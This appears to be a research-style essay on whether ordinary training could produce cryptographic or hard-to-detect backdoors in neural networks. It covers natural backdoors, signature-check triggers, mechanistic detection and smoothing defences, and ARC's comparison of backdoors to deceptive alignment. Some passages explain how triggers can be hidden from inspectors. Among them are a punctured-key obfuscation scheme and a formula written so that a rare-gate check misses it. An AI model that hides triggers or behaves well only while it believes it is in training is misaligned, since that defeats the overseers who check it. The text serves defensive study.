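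Bogdanov and colleagues find it remarkable that such a natural part of machine learning has cryptographic hardness. Cryptography usually requires careful design, and a small change to an implementation can destroy its security. Most cryptographic systems use exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, which a network trained on noisy data can't easily express. This supports the intuition that training wouldn't produce a standard cipher by chance. But the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues uses only Gaussian weights and ordinary multiplication, so not all cryptographic structure needs such precision.

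Planting a key also doesn't make the network easier to exploit for anyone without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues show that if a search without the key finds a very close collision in a fraction p of tampered networks, the same search must succeed on honest networks with probability at least about p², provided the distributions of tampered and honest networks are close enough. A 1% success rate on tampered networks would then imply a rate of at least about 0.01% on honest ones, and even this would contradict the hardness assumption if the search were efficient.

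Honest networks of this kind therefore show that exploitable structure can arise without an attacker. The only thing missing is someone who knows the key, and without the key, exploiting the structure requires solving the hard problem.

Ordinary training also produces weaknesses that people can find. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studies natural backdoors in models of program code, where some feature of the input reliably causes a wrong prediction even though the model was trained normally on clean data. It traces them to shortcuts, or correlations in the data that the model picks up unintentionally. An earlier study of images, text and other data, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), found at least one natural backdoor in each of 56 normally trained models. The triggers were often smaller than those that attackers insert.

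An attacker needs the model and a few sample inputs to find these triggers, but no secret. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from adversarial examples in the same way. Adversarial examples are small input changes that cause errors in many honest models, and anyone can potentially exploit them, whereas a backdoor is meant to require the key. Natural backdoors are therefore evidence that training creates hidden weaknesses, but not that it creates key-dependent ones.

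### A key made from random starting weights

Before training, a network computes a function that depends on its random initial weights, and a copy with the same weights computes the same function. The weights therefore act as a key, which is easy to make because a program only has to draw random bits. The hardness theorems concern the much harder task of recovering a key that someone else has drawn.

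To turn a random function into a backdoor, training would have to build a check that compares inputs with the key, and connect that check to some change in behaviour. For the backdoor to resist white-box inspection, training would also have to hide the key and the check from someone who can read the weights.

Suppose the check has 100 parts, and a random input passes each part independently with probability one half. Among ten trillion unrelated training examples, the expected number that pass the whole check is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸, so building the check wouldn't lower the training loss. Building 60 of the parts wouldn't lower it either, because probably no example would pass even those 60. A long parity has the same problem, since getting most of the relevant bits right doesn't lower the loss.

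Fitting the data also doesn't require removing such a check if one somehow arose. Other parts of the training procedure might remove it. For example, weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, which would tend to erode weights that do nothing useful.

A different loss might reward secrecy. If developers searched for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalised the model for each one they found, bad behaviour with a hard-to-find trigger would be penalised less than bad behaviour with an obvious one, so even partial progress towards hiding a trigger would lower the loss. Something else would still have to reward the bad behaviour itself, since dropping it would avoid the penalty completely. Even then, training might only make the trigger obscure enough to escape the searches in use, which falls well short of cryptography. This is speculation, but it shows that the answer depends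 on the loss as well as on the random start.

### Must learned algorithms have findable pieces?

One informal view of training, which generalises the point about partial credit, is that gradient descent can learn an algorithm only if it consists of simpler pieces that each lower the loss and can be found without exponential luck. The results on staircases and leap complexity fit this view well. Furman and colleagues likewise describe the gradual assembly of earlier computations into later ones as central to modern accounts of deep learning. They cite Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, who studied tree-shaped circuits and attribute the difference between parities and learnable targets to local correlations.

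If this is right, whether useful intermediate stages exist matters more than a lower bound on one way of finding a complete algorithm. But the formal results cover only particular families of targets, and nobody has a general definition of an intermediate stage that would settle the question for a large language model.

The geometry of the loss may explain why missing pieces are such an obstacle. Existing guarantees that gradient descent escapes saddle points in polynomial time cover only saddles where the loss curves downwards in some direction. The parity saddle that Furman and colleagues analyse is much flatter, and they conjecture that similar saddles may occur for hard targets in general. They also cite a proof by Anandkumar and Ge that without downward curvature, it can be NP-hard to find even a fourth-order local minimum, which is roughly a point where no small move lowers the loss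 by more than the fifth power of the move's length. That is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that training encounters such cases.

A 100-part check on a freshly drawn key has no obvious intermediate stages that would be useful on their own. But training might assemble such a check from components the model had learned for other reasons, such as arithmetic and memorised numbers.

### Keys and checks in the training data

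Web text contains public keys, signed messages, explanations of signature schemes and worked examples of the arithmetic. People publish these for ordinary purposes, so key material can enter the training data without anyone intending a backdoor. A model needs only the public key to check a signature, so the secret signing key never has to appear in the data.

The small RSA example with N = 55 also works for signatures. The signature of a message is a number whose cube leaves that message as its remainder after division by 55. To check that 8 is the signature of 17, one does two multiplications:

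- 8 × 8 = 64, which leaves 9.
- 9 × 8 = 72, which leaves 17.

The owner of the secret exponent 27 signs by raising 17 to that power and taking the remainder, which is 8. With a modulus of about 600 digits, checking the signature still takes only two multiplications with remainders, but nobody knows an efficient way to sign without the secret. Practical schemes also scramble the message before signing it, but checking is still easy and there is still no known efficient way to sign without the secret.

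Verifying a signature isn't hard to learn just because signing without the private key is hard. Anyone with the public key can write out every intermediate result of the verification, and a model can learn multiplication and remainders separately, since they are useful for other tasks. Work on parities shows that with later training, a model can sometimes do without the written steps.

A learner can even recover the public modulus from signed messages. Suppose the message 17 has signature 8 and the message 9 has signature 4. Subtracting each message from the cube of its signature gives 8³ − 17 = 495 and 4³ − 9 = 55. Both results are multiples of the modulus, and their greatest common divisor is the modulus itself, 55. The same calculation works with large numbers, given a few signed messages. A defender can therefore reconstruct the whole checking rule and still be unable to produce a new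 trigger.

Ordinary training data rarely give a model a reason to attach hidden behaviour to a signature check. A model could conceivably learn from software documentation to imitate a program that obeys only signed commands. If it learned to check the signatures correctly, only the holder of the signing key could give it valid commands. But the model would find the exact arithmetic on 600-digit numbers difficult without writing out the steps, and if it wrote them out, a reader could see the check.

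Even if a model did learn this, the result might still be detectable. In the black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone who reads the weights may be able to see the signature check. They also think data poisoning would probably not give white-box undetectability, given earlier spectral tests that look for statistical traces of poisoning. For public keys, the premise that nobody supplies a key is weaker than it looks, but public keys alone don't lead to an undetectable backdoor.

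### What a capable model could compute for itself

A pretrained model may be able to compute functions that it could not have learned from labelled examples by gradient descent. If it knows enough mathematics or can run programs, it could follow the published instructions for a cipher, generate a key and use it. This is consistent with the theorems, which limit what a learner can infer about a hidden key from labels, because here the model chooses the key itself.

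Whether the key can be recovered then depends on where it is stored. If it is in the model's input or in notes that the model reads back, anyone who sees everything the model receives can read it too, as in Kaneko's analysis of secrets. If the model generates a key and then discards it, running the same model again will reproduce the key only if the random numbers are also the same.

The key could reach the weights if developers later trained on text the model had written. That text might contain the key, encrypted messages or examples chosen to fit the key. The model would then have chosen some of the training data, which would reopen two of the routes on Kaneko's list, labels and chosen inputs, without any human attacker.

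A model could compute with keys long before ordinary training produced key-dependent structure in its weights. Lower bounds on gradient descent don't address whether a model would have any reason to compute with keys or store such structure, which depends on its goals and training.

### How far the lower bounds apply to real training

Real training only partly meets the conditions of the parity theorems. Its sampling and rounding errors aren't independent Gaussian noise, its batches are finite, and pretrained weights aren't symmetric across inputs.

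These gaps matter for parities but not for pseudorandom functions, whose hardness proof applies to every efficient training procedure. Doubting the noise model is therefore no reason to expect training to recover a cryptographic key from input-output examples.

Even for parities, the fact that a lower bound doesn't cover a case isn't evidence that training succeeds there. There is a proof that SGD can learn long parities on uniform inputs from final answers alone, but except in special cases such as nearly full parities, it relies on starting weights designed for the purpose.

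Gradient descent's success with images and ordinary text is weak evidence in the other direction, because designers of cryptographic functions try to remove every regularity that an efficient learner could use. Furman and colleagues call worst-case hardness an unrealistic picture of practical training, and infer that practical targets must have some property that hard ones lack.

### Hard to learn and hard to detect

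These bounds do not limit how hard a trained network can be to understand. A function is hard to learn if no efficient method can predict it from examples, while a backdoor is hard to detect if no efficient method can recognise either the backdoor in a finished model or the input that triggers it. Either kind of hardness can occur without the other.

Decision trees show how detection can be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns all polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples. But for the same game as before, with a random trigger, they found a defence that only has to look at the path a suspicious input takes through the tree.

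Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change its answer on fewer than one in 2⁶⁰ inputs. A random input follows a given path of d questions with probability 2⁻ᵈ. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits its two paths ask about, so those paths must have more than 60 questions in total. A random trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking a path of 30 or more questions in the original tree. If that path is shorter, the path in the altered tree must have more than 30. The defender can therefore flag any input whose path in the altered tree has 30 or more questions, without learning the tree or testing another input.

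Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the model computes its answer. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which a simple mechanistic defence fails. With four bits, the original function is

x₃ AND x₄

and the altered one is

((((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃)

These agree on every input except 1110. With 50 bits, a longer formula of the same kind differs from the original on just one of 2⁵⁰ inputs. Yet on random inputs, each gate receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so an inspector who looks for rarely used gates sees nothing unusual. Rewriting the four-bit formula reveals the trick:

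(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

In the 50-bit version, the first part becomes an AND of 49 bits, which is almost never on. The example involves no cryptography, and a more careful inspector could find the trigger. But it shows that a reasonable test can miss a hidden exception just because of how the formula is written. A trained network is far larger, and nobody has a general method for rewriting it in a readable form.

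Current detectors also miss weaknesses that involve no key. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, existing scanners, which mainly targeted backdoors that somebody had inserted, found at most 65 natural backdoors in the 56 models, while the paper's own detectors found 315.

A detector could also make the opposite mistake and report a backdoor in a clean model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on backdoor detection, hypothesises that natural weaknesses in the model could cause this. If so, an alarm may reveal a real weakness without showing that anybody planted it.

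Defenders may be able to neutralise a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original and altered inputs give almost the same average. The average also stays accurate if the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. But the method works only if the activating change is limited in size, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change.

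### Treating training as an adversary

ARC compares backdoors to deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system would deliberately behave well in training so that it could act uncooperatively later. The cooperative system corresponds to the original model, the deceptive system to the backdoored model, and a clue that the system is no longer in training to the trigger. ARC acknowledges that it is difficult to treat the training process as the attacker, because an attacker without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic for training.

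In the analogy, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can reliably detect the trigger if the altered model differs from the original on far fewer than one in V inputs, where V is the VC dimension of the class of models. For neural networks, V is similar to the number of parameters. The result looks reassuring at first, because if a network with a billion parameters misbehaved on many more than one in a billion inputs, training on billions of examples would probably encounter the bad behaviour and correct it. Any bad behaviour that survived would then be rare enough for the defence to work.

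ARC nevertheless doubts that the defence would work against deceptive alignment. The defender retrains on samples and takes a majority vote of the new models, which works when the trigger is chosen at random because the samples are unlikely to include it. A deceptive system's trigger would instead depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training. Retraining might also recreate whatever made the first model deceptive. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the computation by which a model concludes that it isn't in training.

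The proof that defence can fail for general circuits uses a much more precise construction. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function and its key, then makes a "punctured" key that computes the function everywhere except at the trigger. The function's output at the trigger still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The attacker writes the opposite output into the program at the trigger and obfuscates the whole program.

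The results on learning keys support ARC's doubt that ordinary training would produce this exact construction. They don't affect its broader concern about looser obfuscation, because a network doesn't need a secret key to be hard to read.

ARC also points out that defenders have an advantage over a client who receives only a finished model, because they can observe the whole training process. In the punctured construction, a defender with the original key could easily recognise the trigger. By analogy, a defender might use a record of training to learn how a hidden behaviour arose. ARC suggests studying games in which the defender sees a trace of the attacker's computation.

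How much such a record helps depends on where the key came from. If training first computed a key and then built a check around it, the record would contain that computation, although finding it could still be hard. When a random compression layer is sampled honestly, the record contains no such computation, because the weights are chosen without computing a collision. Finding a collision from that record is as hard as finding one from the weights.
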